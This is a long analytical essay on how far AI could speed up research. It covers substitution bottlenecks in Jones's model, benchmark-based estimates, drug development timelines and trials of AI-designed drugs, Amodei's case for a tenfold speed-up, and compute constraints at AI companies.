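| −1/4 | 2.9 |
| −1/2 | 1.9 |
| −1 | 1.6 |

If Jones is right that economics did not speed up tenfold, the geometric mean in the first row looks wrong, at least if calculation had a 20 percent share. With a 10 percent share, even the geometric mean would predict a speed-up of less than five, which fits his observation. The other rows fit it with either share. To choose between −1 and −1/4, we would need to know whether software made economics 1.6 or 2.9 times faster, and we can't tell that from a general impression of the field's progress.

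Jones describes telescopes and microscopes as virtually infinite improvements on human sight, and he observes in his San Francisco Fed talk that astronomers still struggle with dark matter and dark energy, while biologists still cannot cure many diseases. But unsolved problems do not show that progress was slow. Nobody could have asked about dark matter without telescopes. A better test is to compare the pace of astronomy before and after the telescope, and that pace may have risen many times over.

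AlphaFold is a better example for Jones, because drug development has countable outcomes. He argues that it radically improved one important task without speeding up drug design as a whole very much. But AlphaFold is recent and drugs take years to develop, so some of its effect may not have appeared yet.

Jones takes his example of particle physics from Bronwyn Hall's published comment on his paper (Hall 2025). The example is evidence about a different quantity in the model, the share of tasks that people keep. A field where people keep most of the tasks will speed up only modestly for any θ well below zero, so particle physics mainly shows that machines can improve greatly without automating a large share of tasks. That may be the more important lesson for forecasting AI, since the automation share matters more than machine productivity in Jones's own results.

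### Spending and substitution in the long run

Economists can also estimate σ by measuring how laboratories' spending on research machines and researchers changes as the relative prices of the two change. When machines become cheaper relative to people, a laboratory with strong bottlenecks (σ below 1) buys more machine work but spends a smaller share of its budget on it. If σ is exactly 1, as in the Cobb-Douglas form, the share stays the same. If σ is above 1, the share rises.

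Machines usually take over new tasks as they improve, which makes σ hard to estimate from prices and spending. In the earlier example, machines do half of the laboratory's tasks, have a cost advantage of 4 and receive a third of the money. If they become four times as productive, with θ at −1 and no change in who does what, their share of spending falls to 20 percent. But if the laboratory also reorganises over the following decade so that machines do two thirds of the tasks, their share returns to exactly one third. An economist who saw only the prices and the spending would conclude that σ is 1 and that perfect machines would make research infinitely fast. In fact σ was 0.5 throughout, and perfect machines could speed up the reorganised laboratory by a further factor of 2.25 at most.

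National statistics on research spending add to the problem by grouping buildings and materials with machines. Jones notes that Hall also examines how to measure these shares and what they imply. An estimate of σ between research labour and research capital therefore does not necessarily measure how one task substitutes for another, and using it directly in Jones's ceiling formula could be badly misleading.

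The example also illustrates the main objection to strong bottlenecks, that substitution becomes easier with time. In the first month after an AI system arrives, a laboratory has the same staff, equipment and projects as before. Over ten years, it could choose questions that need fewer experiments, replace some experiments with simulations, and build equipment that runs hundreds of tests at once. The slow task would then take up a smaller part of each project. On this view, estimates from existing teams and methods measure a short-run θ, and the long-run value is closer to zero.

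Much of this flexibility is real. In the example, better machines alone raise progress by a factor of 1.44, and reorganisation brings the total to 2.25. But the extra gain comes from moving tasks to machines, which Jones's model counts as a higher automation share rather than a weaker bottleneck. It will continue only as long as there are more tasks to move. Anyone who forecasts unlimited acceleration from a long-run σ of 1 is in effect assuming that these tasks will never run out.

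Jones's history of research tools offers a further reply to the long-run objection. Astronomers have had four centuries to reorganise their work around the telescope, and economists have had decades to do so around statistical software, yet Jones still sees bottlenecks in both fields. If reorganisation regularly removed bottlenecks, these should have gone by now. This reply depends on evidence about how fast those fields advanced, and that evidence is poor. The tools were also narrow. An AI system might help an astronomer redesign a project, which a telescope cannot do. The long-run objection is therefore more persuasive for AI than it would have been for earlier tools, but it remains a prediction about which tasks AI will be able to take over.

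### What a benchmark score can reveal

The automation share and machine productivity should be easier to measure than θ, because researchers can test AI systems directly on research tasks. AI developers already do this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing systems. Jones proposes using benchmarks to supply values for his model. His main example is PaperBench (2025), by Giulio Starace and colleagues, which tests whether AI systems can replicate 20 machine-learning papers. PaperBench divides the work into 8,316 tasks that a grader can mark individually. It also measures how well people did and how long people and AI systems took. The best system completed 21 percent of the replication tasks in early 2025, but that result is too old to describe current AI.

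Jones suggests that researchers find the tasks an AI can do reliably and more cheaply than a person, and use their share of all tasks as γ. For each of those tasks, they would calculate the AI's cost advantage by dividing the cost of a correct result from a person by the cost of a correct result from the AI. They would then average these advantages to get the overall advantage, C, using the type of average that θ requires.

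If AI did 21 percent of replication perfectly and for free, and people had previously done all of it at equal cost per task, the maximum speed-up with θ at −1 would be 1/0.79², or about 1.6. But 21 percent could mean that a system always succeeds at 21 percent of the tasks or that it succeeds 21 percent of the time at all of them. In the first case γ is 0.21, while in the second it depends on how much it costs to tell the system's successes from its failures.

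Suppose a person charges $90 for a correct result, while the AI charges $3 per attempt and succeeds 21 percent of the time. If a computer can recognise a correct result at no cost, the AI produces one for about $14 on average, and the laboratory should use the AI. If someone has to check each attempt at a cost of $20, the average rises to about $110, and the laboratory should use the person. An AI with the same benchmark score could therefore take over the task in one laboratory but not in another. For this reason, Jones thinks that AI systems that can verify their own work could be critical for raising the automation share.

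Counting tasks can also be misleading. Some of the 8,316 tasks must take much longer than others, and the ceiling depends on their share of the cost. If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks on a list, but those tasks accounted for only 30 percent of the cost of a project done entirely by humans, perfect performance on them would give a ceiling of about 2, while the task count would suggest a ceiling of 100.

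Replicating a paper also covers less of the research process than producing one, because someone else has already chosen the question, found a method that works and decided the result was worth publishing. A γ estimated from PaperBench measures only replication, so the γ for machine-learning research as a whole could be much lower if AI is weak at those steps.

### Average scores and averages of costs

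Jones objects that ordinary benchmark scores are arithmetic means, which suit exams better than projects. In a project with 50 necessary steps, a system that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete the project only 36 percent of the time, if its errors are independent and nobody corrects them. At 99.9 percent per step, it will complete the project 95 percent of the time. One system can therefore need supervision while another with almost the same score needs hardly any. The effect is weaker where errors are easy to spot and fix, as when a program crashes.

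Averaging cost advantages requires the same care. Suppose a project has five equally important kinds of task, which all cost the same when people do them. AI is 1,000 times cheaper than a person at the first, 100 times at the second, 10 times at the third and 2 times at the fourth. It costs more than a person at the fifth, so people keep that one and γ is 0.8. The arithmetic mean of the four advantages is 278. With θ at −1, the average that Jones's model uses is only 12, because the laboratory spends most of its AI budget on those of the four tasks where AI's cost advantage is smallest.

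The project then goes 5.4 times faster per dollar than if people did everything. With θ at −1/4, the same test results give an average advantage of 22 and a speed-up of 10. Two people could therefore agree about everything the AI had done in the tests and still disagree about whether it is transformative in Jones's sense. Better benchmarks cannot resolve that disagreement unless they also provide evidence about θ.

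### An experiment to measure θ

Jones proposes gathering that evidence through experiments. Researchers would choose an outcome, such as a successful replication, list the tasks it requires, vary the inputs to those tasks, and record the effect on the outcome. This would avoid the main weakness of the data on teams, because the experimenters would decide who received which help.

He does not give a detailed design, but a simple one would have four groups. One group works as usual, one gets AI help with writing code, one gets help with checking results, and one gets both. Suppose the two tasks matter equally, everyone spends a fixed amount of time on each, and the help makes a task ten times more productive. If output is the geometric mean of productivity on the two tasks, each kind of help alone multiplies output by 3.16, and both together multiply it by 10, the product of the separate gains.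 If output is the harmonic mean, each alone multiplies it by only 1.82, but both together still multiply it by 10, which is more than the product of the separate gains, 3.3.

The gap between the joint gain and the product of the separate gains would therefore help to identify θ. The gap would be smaller if teams could move time from the easier task to the harder one. With θ at −1, each kind of help alone would then raise output about 2.3 times, and the product would be 5.3. The experimenters would have to fix or record the hours spent on each task to avoid repeating the ambiguity in the data on teams.

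The experiment would need to measure output on a scale where doubling is meaningful, such as the number of correct replications per month. A grader's mark out of 100 would not work, because a team that scores 60 cannot improve tenfold. Each group would also need enough teams to distinguish moderate speed-ups from luck, and skilled researchers are expensive. It would probably be easiest to start in software and machine learning, where teams can finish a project in days and a computer can check much of the result. An estimate from those fields might not hold in biology, where the slow step is often a physical experiment.

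An experiment lasting a few weeks would also measure θ before anyone had time to reorganise. Repeating it a year later, with teams that had used the tools throughout and could redesign their projects, would show how much the bottlenecks had eased. Experimenters could also record which tasks people had handed over to AI in the meantime, to distinguish the effect of automating more tasks from that of easier substitution between the remaining ones.

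## Laboratory experiments and clinical trials

Drug development depends on slow physical experiments and trials in patients. It is one of the few kinds of research with good records of how long each stage takes, what it costs and how often it fails. Sertkaya and Berger (2024) compiled estimates of all three in *Drug Development* for the US Department of Health and Human Services.

### From compound to approval

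In the non-clinical stage, researchers choose a biological target, find a compound that acts on it and test the compound in animals. Phase 1 trials, with about 50 people on average, then check safety and dose. Phase 2 trials, with about 235 patients on average, look for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 trials, with about 630, measure its benefits and harms. Finally, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence.

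| Stage | Length (months) | Months until next stage starts | Cost ($ million) | Chance of moving on | Where AI can help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-clinical | 31.2 | 31.2 | 11.8 | 68% | Choosing targets, designing compounds |
| Phase 1 | 27.8 | 16.6 | 7.1 | 60% | Choosing doses, analysing data |
| Phase 2 | 34.0 | 27.2 | 20.9 | 36% | Choosing patients and outcome measures |
| Phase 3 | 38.0 | 25.9 | 89.3 | 66% | Finding patients and sites, analysing data |
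| FDA review | 16.2 | 16.2 | 2.6 | 88% | Drafting and checking documents |

The costs are in 2018 dollars and cover a single candidate drug. Only 8.5 percent of candidates that enter the non-clinical stage reach the market.

The stages would last 147 months if run one after another. But companies usually start one phase before the previous one has finished, so a successful drug takes about 117 months, or just under ten years.

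The estimates do not separate thinking from laboratory work, so the effect of cutting all thinking time to zero is uncertain. If this eliminated the entire non-clinical stage, including animal tests, which is a generous assumption, the drug would take 86 months, a calendar speed-up of 1.36. If only half of that stage is thinking, the speed-up is 1.15. Planning and analysis also take time during the trials. If AI removed the non-clinical stage and a tenth of the time from Phase 1 to submission, and the FDA decided immediately, the speed-up would be only 1.9.

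Other estimates of the timeline change this result somewhat. The Scientist's *Understanding the Drug Development Process* estimates about six years for discovery alone, followed by two to three years of preclinical work, four to seven years of trials and up to a year of review. At the midpoints of those ranges, instant discovery would give a speed-up of 1.7. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, cites an average of 10.5 years from Phase 1 to authorisation. With that figure, removing the whole non-clinical stage gives a speed-up of only 1.25.

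Progress per dollar could rise more than this, because most of the money goes on drugs that fail. For each approved drug, about 12 candidates enter the non-clinical stage, eight enter Phase 1 and five enter Phase 2. Together they cost about $454 million, of which the successful drug accounts for $132 million. The total rises to $845 million once Sertkaya and Berger add the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. If AI could pick only the candidates that would succeed, the industry would get 3.4 times as many drugs for its money, although each drug would still take ten years. Doubling only the Phase 2 success rate would give it 1.5 times as many.

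### A hypothetical biology project

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) covers ordinary biomedical projects, which rarely go as far as a large trial. It divides a project into nine tasks: knowledge synthesis, hypothesis generation, experiment design, ethics approval and permits, experiment execution, data analysis, interpretation of results, manuscript preparation and publication. It classifies experiment execution as physical and the other eight as cognitive.

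Hebenstreit and colleagues then collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either below 3 or far higher, above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for cognitive ones. They used a factor of 2 to represent current AI as it spreads through research. For a future AI that works with little supervision, they assumed 100 for cognitive tasks and 25 for physical tasks.

These two numbers are assumptions drawn from the upper group of reports, though people sometimes treat them as ceilings. One of the cognitive reports describes PaperQA2, an AI system that wrote encyclopaedia-style articles in eight minutes, while human editors say they need 10 to 40 hours. One of the physical reports describes an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days. Its developers estimated that a person would need half a day for each, which gives a speed-up of about 40. However, the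 system handled 16 samples at once, and the estimate compares it with a chemist who does one experiment at a time, which is an easier test than a comparison with a well-equipped laboratory.

To combine the factors, Hebenstreit and colleagues invented a 36-month project, about the length of a PhD. It has 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work. Three of the physical months are biological waiting, such as the time cells take to grow, which no technology shortens. The formula divides the compressible time by the speed-up and adds the waiting back. It gives these project lengths in months:

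| | Physical work at today's speed | Physical work 2 times faster | Physical work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work at today's speed | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2 times faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

With both high factors, the project takes 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up in calendar time. Biological waiting grows from 8 percent of the project to 83 percent. Even if all the other work took no time, the speed-up would be only twelvefold.

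The tenfold speed-up therefore depends mostly on assuming three months of waiting. With six months of waiting, the same factors would give a speed-up of 5.6, and if all 12 physical months were waiting, the speed-up would be 2.9. A mouse study of ageing and a test of enzymes in a dish could fall at opposite ends of that range.

The 24 cognitive months are also harder to compress than purely cognitive work, because they include waiting for ethics committees and journals. If this waiting took up six of the months and did not get shorter, the speed-up would fall to 3.8.

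Hebenstreit and colleagues also surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. The projects took 72 months on average, and cognitive tasks took up 73 percent of that time. Nearly all of the researchers thought the high factors were too optimistic for the scientific core of the work: seven of seven for designing experiments, seven of eight for running them, and seven of eight for generating hypotheses. They found the factors more believable for ethics approval and writing manuscripts. One pointed out that drawing blood from 200 people takes a definite amount of time. All eight rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six rated it as major or crucial.

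Eight people are too few to settle the question, and expertise in running experiments does not make someone good at forecasting AI. But their doubts matter for the overall speed-up. If physical work became only twice as fast, the hypothetical project would be 4.7 times as fast instead of 10, even if cognitive work became 100 times as fast.

The study deliberately leaves out the possibility that researchers will replace experiments with simulations. AlphaFold and GNoME are the best-known attempts to do something like this.

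### Two predictions that became nearly free

Before AlphaFold, finding the shape of a protein could take months or years of laboratory work. AlphaFold made a good prediction available for almost any protein at almost no cost. A protein's shape is an early clue in drug design, but Jones notes that cells attach phosphate groups to proteins, which changes how active they are, so researchers still have to measure a protein's behaviour in living cells with techniques such as mass spectrometry.

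The predicted shapes often need checking. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2024), Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with maps from X-ray experiments. Many matched closely, but even some predictions that AlphaFold rated very high confidence were wrong in overall shape or in detail. The version they tested also did not account for molecules bound to the protein, such as drugs.

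Drug approvals cannot yet confirm or refute Jones's view that AlphaFold will speed up drug design only modestly. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and a drug that took the average 117 months from then would reach the market in about 2031.

GNoME reduced the work needed to predict which crystals are stable. DeepMind used it to propose 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of which it predicted to be stable. By the time of publication in 2023, other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. These results support the predictions of stability, but they do not show that the materials are useful.

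In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list of 380,000 materials and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Chemists can make and test only a tiny fraction of the list.

In 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disowned a widely cited paper that seemed to show that AI had overcome this problem. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an MIT doctoral student, had reported in 2024 that an AI tool led scientists at a large company to discover 44 percent more materials. MIT said that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, so the paper is not evidence about AI's effect on research.

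### Automated laboratories

A robot that makes and tests materials could in principle remove the queue that GNoME created. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their automated A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues (2024) reanalysed its results and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. Its software had misread the X-ray patterns, and many of the compounds it made were already known. The robots had sped up synthesis, but identifying the products had become the weak point.

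The automated laboratories that Hebenstreit and colleagues reviewed in 2025 vary widely in how much they speed up work. A robotic chemistry system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, about 1.7 times as fast. A system that photographs bacterial colonies and picks out the interesting ones isolated 2,000 colonies an hour, more than 20 times the manual rate.

A protein-engineering project shows how much the speed-up from laboratory robots depends on logistics and planning. The project took six months, compared with the usual 6 to 12, partly because samples had to travel between sites. Its researchers estimated that better planning would cut the time to two months, and that the same machines could at best finish in one to two weeks if they ran continuously. By these estimates, the equipment could make the work 15 to 50 times faster, but the project achieved at most a twofold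 speed-up.

A company that rents out remote-controlled laboratory equipment reported a similar gap. According to its internal figures, customers got publishable data in 24 hours instead of three months, about 90 times faster, but their time to publication only halved, from 1.96 years to one year. A single three-month saving can't explain a reduction of almost a year, so customers may have run several rounds of experiments or saved time in other ways.

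Hebenstreit and colleagues also found reports of practical problems with such laboratories. Faults are hard to fix remotely, and a system built for one protocol is hard to adapt when a team changes direction, as academic teams often do. The high fixed cost makes automation a poor choice for small, one-off projects. Robots also have to wait for cells to grow, though they can tend many more cultures than people can in the meantime.

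### AI-designed drugs in trials

According to a count from the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, relayed by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, 117 drugs that companies had developed with help from AI had entered human trials. Sixty had completed Phase 1 and eight had completed Phase 2. These figures do not give a success rate, because a drug can complete a phase without succeeding in it and many of the other drugs are still being tested.

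*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) estimated success rates of 80 to 90 percent in Phase 1 and about 40 percent in Phase 2, compared with Sertkaya and Berger's averages of 60 and 36 percent for all drugs. The pattern is plausible, because Phase 1 depends largely on whether the compound is safe and behaves well in the body, and AI helps chemists with both. Phase 2 depends more on whether researchers have understood the disease. However, the Phase 2 figure came from only ten drugs. With Sertkaya and Berger's costs, raising Phase 1 success from 60 to 85 percent would give only 14 percent more approved drugs per dollar.

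Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the clearest case of AI being used from the start of drug development. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company, used AI both to choose the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the compound. Insilico reported reaching a candidate ready for preclinical tests in 18 months, a step that usually takes at least five to six years, according to Hebenstreit and colleagues. The Scientist gives a timeline of nearly 15 years for the whole process, so saving four years would speed it up by a factor of about 1.4.

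The Phase 2a trial had 71 patients in four groups. According to IntuitionLabs, the amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so the difference could be much smaller in a larger trial. AJMC reported that the investigators called for longer trials with more varied patients. Members of the team wrote in *AI Meets IPF* that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet made it through clinical testing.

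Chung (2026) reports in *AI-designed Drug Rentosertib Advances Into Phase III Trial for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* that Insilico has since begun a Phase 3 trial. If the drug takes the average of about 42 months from the start of Phase 3 to approval, it would reach patients around the end of 2029.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is further along. Takeda announced in September 2026 that the FDA had accepted its application for priority review, with a decision due in the first quarter of 2027. The application is based on Phase 3 data from nearly 3,000 patients, and about 70 percent of those who took the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. In a separate trial, 36.5 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at 16 weeks, compared with 13.9 percent on deucravacitinib, an approved pill with the same target, according to HealthDay's *EADV*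 (2026).

AI's share of the credit for this success is harder to determine. Aigazine describes zasocitinib as the product of AI techniques at Nimbus Therapeutics, which later sold it to Takeda. But Nimbus relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of molecules, and other companies were already pursuing the same target. Zasocitinib is good evidence that computers can help chemists design a better compound, but weaker evidence that AI can find new ways to treat a disease.

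The psoriasis trials suggest that part of a drug's timeline could be shortened. Doctors could see the main result after 16 weeks, and Takeda's follow-up ran to 52 weeks, while an average Phase 3 programme lasts 38 months. In diseases like this one, much of the time must go on tasks such as opening hospital sites, recruiting patients and preparing data. AI might shorten these steps without changing how fast the drug works. It could not shorten the follow-up in a trial that has to count heart attacks over five years.

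### Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei explains why he expects biology to speed up far more than these timelines suggest.

Each member of Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses" would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He repeats this definition of "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots add little. Intelligence is likewise one input among several, and its value depends on the task and the period. He rejects both the view that a superintelligence would solve everything within days and the view that data and social obstacles would make it nearly worthless.

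He agrees with much of the pessimists' case. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and human studies can take years or decades. Biological data are noisy and seldom isolate a single cause. The body's chemistry is so complex that an intervention's effects are hard to predict, and clinical trials add bureaucracy.

Amodei pictures AI as a "virtual biologist" that does the whole job, including choosing experiments, inventing instruments, and running the work through robots or by instructing people, as the head of a laboratory instructs graduate students. Many biologists instead picture a tool that improves data analysis but cannot produce more data.

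He then argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, most of them new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He thinks talent limits the rate of these discoveries because the same few people often make more than one, many came years later than they could have, and many began as small projects that few people thought promising. Most of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so a large population of AI researchers could pursue hundreds at once.

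On this basis he expects at least a tenfold speed-up, or 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in a decade, which is the same hundredfold rate. Both positions can hold if the delay is fixed and projects run in parallel, because thousands of projects could then finish within a few years even though none could finish in a few months. AI could also reduce the number of rounds needed by choosing better experiments and learning more from each one.

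Amodei's main point about clinical trials is that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A company needs a huge study to detect a few extra months of survival, but in a standard trial, a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients. Regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks future drugs could take about a year in total. That would be a nearly tenfold speed-up over the present average of 117 months.

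The vaccines are a favourable example because infections were so common that the trials quickly gathered enough cases, and governments paid for companies to run steps in parallel. A drug for a slowly progressing disease would have neither advantage.

CRISPR is also weaker evidence than it appears. Amodei writes that biologists had known of this bacterial immune system since the 1980s and took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. But in 1987 they had only reported an odd repeating stretch of DNA. Experiments first confirmed its role in immunity in 2007, and the editing tool followed in 2012. A brilliant reader of the 1987 report would still have needed those experiments, but might have thought of them much sooner.

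### How Jones's reply bears on it

Jones opens his paper with Amodei's passage on marginal returns and accepts the question it raises, but he doubts that AI can pass his automation threshold where experiments are a large part of the work. In his talk, he says that AI may supply plenty of ideas and that experimentation will then be the bottleneck.

This objection still partly applies to the virtual biologist. When an AI tells a graduate student which experiment to run, it has taken over the choice, but running the experiment remains a human task in Jones's model. That would change only if robots ran the experiment or nobody needed to run it any more.

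Jones and Amodei may be closer on laboratory biology than on drugs. In the survey by Hebenstreit and colleagues, cognitive tasks took 73 percent of project time. If they also took 73 percent of the money, and AI did them all perfectly at no cost, Jones's formula with θ at −1 would give a ceiling of about 14. Amodei's tenfold speed-up is below that ceiling, but the margin is small, and real AI would fall short of perfect in many ways. For drugs, trials and review account for about 69 percent of the $454 million that each approval costs, and the same formula gives a ceiling of only 2.1.

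That lower ceiling assumes that trials stay as large as they are now and fail as often, which Amodei disputes. In Sertkaya and Berger's cost model, if discovery were free and no drugs failed, an approved drug would cost $120 million, and the same budget would produce 3.8 times as many drugs. If the drugs were also twice as effective, so that Phases 2 and 3 needed a quarter as many patients, the cost would fall to $37 million, and the same budget would produce 12 times as many drugs as it does now.

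Amodei's number is therefore possible without patients responding to treatment any faster, but it requires AI to be right about human biology nearly every time. The Phase 2 results of AI-designed drugs do not yet show that level of accuracy. Smaller trials would also miss more of the rare side effects, so regulators might ask for large trials even when a drug clearly works.

Running more trials in parallel requires more participants. At present failure rates and trial sizes, each approved drug takes about 5,300 trial participants. Ten times as many approvals would need ten times as many volunteers, and hospitals already compete for them in some diseases. Better drugs would ease the shortage, as would animal and cell models that predicted human responses more accurately. Amodei expects AI to develop such models, but researchers would first have to check their predictions against trials in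 people.

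## Computing power in AI research

Jones expects AI to speed up computer-based work the most. This includes research on AI itself, which needs no patients or cell cultures. But researchers can seldom tell by reasoning alone whether an idea will improve an AI model. They have to train one model with the idea and another without it, then compare the two. Each comparison uses computing power, or compute, and adding researchers doesn't give a company more chips to run these comparisons on.

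An AI company uses its chips to test ideas (experiment compute), produce finished models (training compute) and run those models (inference compute). AI systems that work as researchers use inference compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiment compute and inference compute as separate inputs to research, because either one can run short while the other is plentiful.

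These uses compete for compute with one another and with paying customers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Ten described a choice between using scarce compute for a company's own research and selling it to outsiders. One interviewee thought that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. That estimate is about the cost of running AI workers, not about how many experiments they would need.

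### Labour and experiment compute

Economists can combine labour and compute with the same kind of average that Jones uses for tasks. Let L be cognitive labour, meaning the thinking and programming that people and AI workers do, and let E be experiment compute. Both start at 1. Research output R is then

R = [s L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s) E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here s is labour's initial share of the combined cost of the two inputs, assuming the company has divided its budget well. When σ is 1, the formula becomes L^s × E^(1−s). This σ measures how easily labour replaces experiment compute, and it need not equal the σ for substitution between research tasks in Jones's model.

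Suppose AI workers increase cognitive labour a thousandfold while experiment compute stays the same. The table shows the resulting rise in research output.

| Labour's initial share of cost | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33 | 5.6 | 75 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |
| 75% | 3.99 | 178 | 574 |

With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and equal cost shares for labour and compute, output is the harmonic mean of 1,000 and 1, or just under 2. The ceiling is 1 divided by compute's share of the cost, as in Amdahl's law. An AI company that could spend its savings on labour on extra chips would have Jones's ceiling, which is the square of this one, or 4 with equal shares.

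With σ at 1, there is no ceiling. With σ at 2, labour can replace experiments altogether. A company with a thousand times today's labour and no experiment compute would still produce 250 times today's output, which is hard to believe. A σ of 2 might describe moderate changes in the mix of labour and compute, but it is a poor guide to extreme ones.

Duplicated effort would reduce these gains. If progress rose only with the square root of output, the 266 in the table would become a speed-up of about 16.

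### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made what they describe as the first estimate of σ for research at leading AI companies. They collected 27 annual observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For each company and year, they estimated the number of employees, average pay, the rental price of chips and the compute used for research.

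Whitfill and Wu then asked how much more compute per employee companies use when compute becomes cheaper relative to labour. When its relative price falls tenfold, companies use about three times as much compute per employee if σ is 0.5, ten times as much if σ is 1, and a hundred times as much if σ is 2. In the data, compute per employee rose faster than its relative price fell, and they estimated σ at 2.58. With that σ and equal cost shares, a thousandfold rise in labour would increase research output about 330-fold.

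Whitfill and Wu's alternative specification counts experiments instead of raw compute. Researchers may have to test an idea on a fairly large model to find out whether it will help a very large one, so each useful experiment needs more compute as the leading models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided a company's research compute by its training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. They estimated a σ of −0.10. Economic theory rules out a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour alone adds nothing.

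The two specifications give opposite answers because they use prices that moved in opposite directions. The price of a calculation fell relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if σ were above 1. But if the price of a calculation halves while the largest models need ten times as many calculations, a near-frontier experiment costs five times as much. Measured by the cost of such experiments, compute became more expensive while its share of spending grew, as would happen if σ were below 1.

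Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods.

| Sample or method | σ, counting compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for confounding | 2.77 | 0.13 |

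They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but a different method of calculating chip prices lowers the estimate from above 1 to 0.89. The difference between 0.89 and 1 is not statistically significant. Taken at face value with equal cost shares, however, an estimate of 0.89 would mean that a thousandfold rise in labour produces a 16-fold gain instead of a 330-fold one.

The alternative specification has a more basic problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, which was the ratio of OpenAI's spending in 2024, according to the news site The Information. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant for a decade, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed.

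The assumption also weakens their best argument against the specification that counts raw compute. They point out that if that specification were right, adding training compute to the regression should leave the estimate of σ unchanged, but the estimate falls from 2.58 to about zero. However, their figure for research compute is training compute divided by three, so adding training compute automatically explains most of the variation in research compute and leaves little for prices to explain.

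Better data could settle much of this. Separate annual figures for research and final training would show whether companies have been running more or fewer near-frontier experiments. Companies could also randomly vary the compute or staff of similar teams and compare their results. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate σ.

### How AI companies divide their compute

The published figures suggest that companies spend far more on exploration than on training the final models they release. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for R&D in 2024. About $500 million of that, or 10 percent, went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, generating artificial training data and other development work.

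By this estimate, OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other R&D compute for every dollar on final training, while Whitfill and Wu assumed one dollar on research for every three on training. Much of the difference probably comes from how training is defined. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's reported spending included $3 billion on "compute to train models" and $1 billion on research compute, and that it is unclear what each category covered. Epoch AI leaves preparatory "derisking runs" out of its figure for final training, but OpenAI may well have counted them as training.

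A wrong ratio would not by itself change Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ. If research compute had been 27 times larger relative to final training in every year, the correction would cancel out. The estimates depend on whether the ratio changed between 2014 and 2024, and a figure for one company in one year doesn't show that.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives more recent figures. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took $2.38 billion, and training, research and internal use took at least an estimated $5.93 billion. The last figure combines experiments, final training and the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, by its own staff. Epoch AI finds that AI companies other than OpenAI also use much of their compute for experiments.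 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures to help the public follow AI development, one of which is the allocation of compute.

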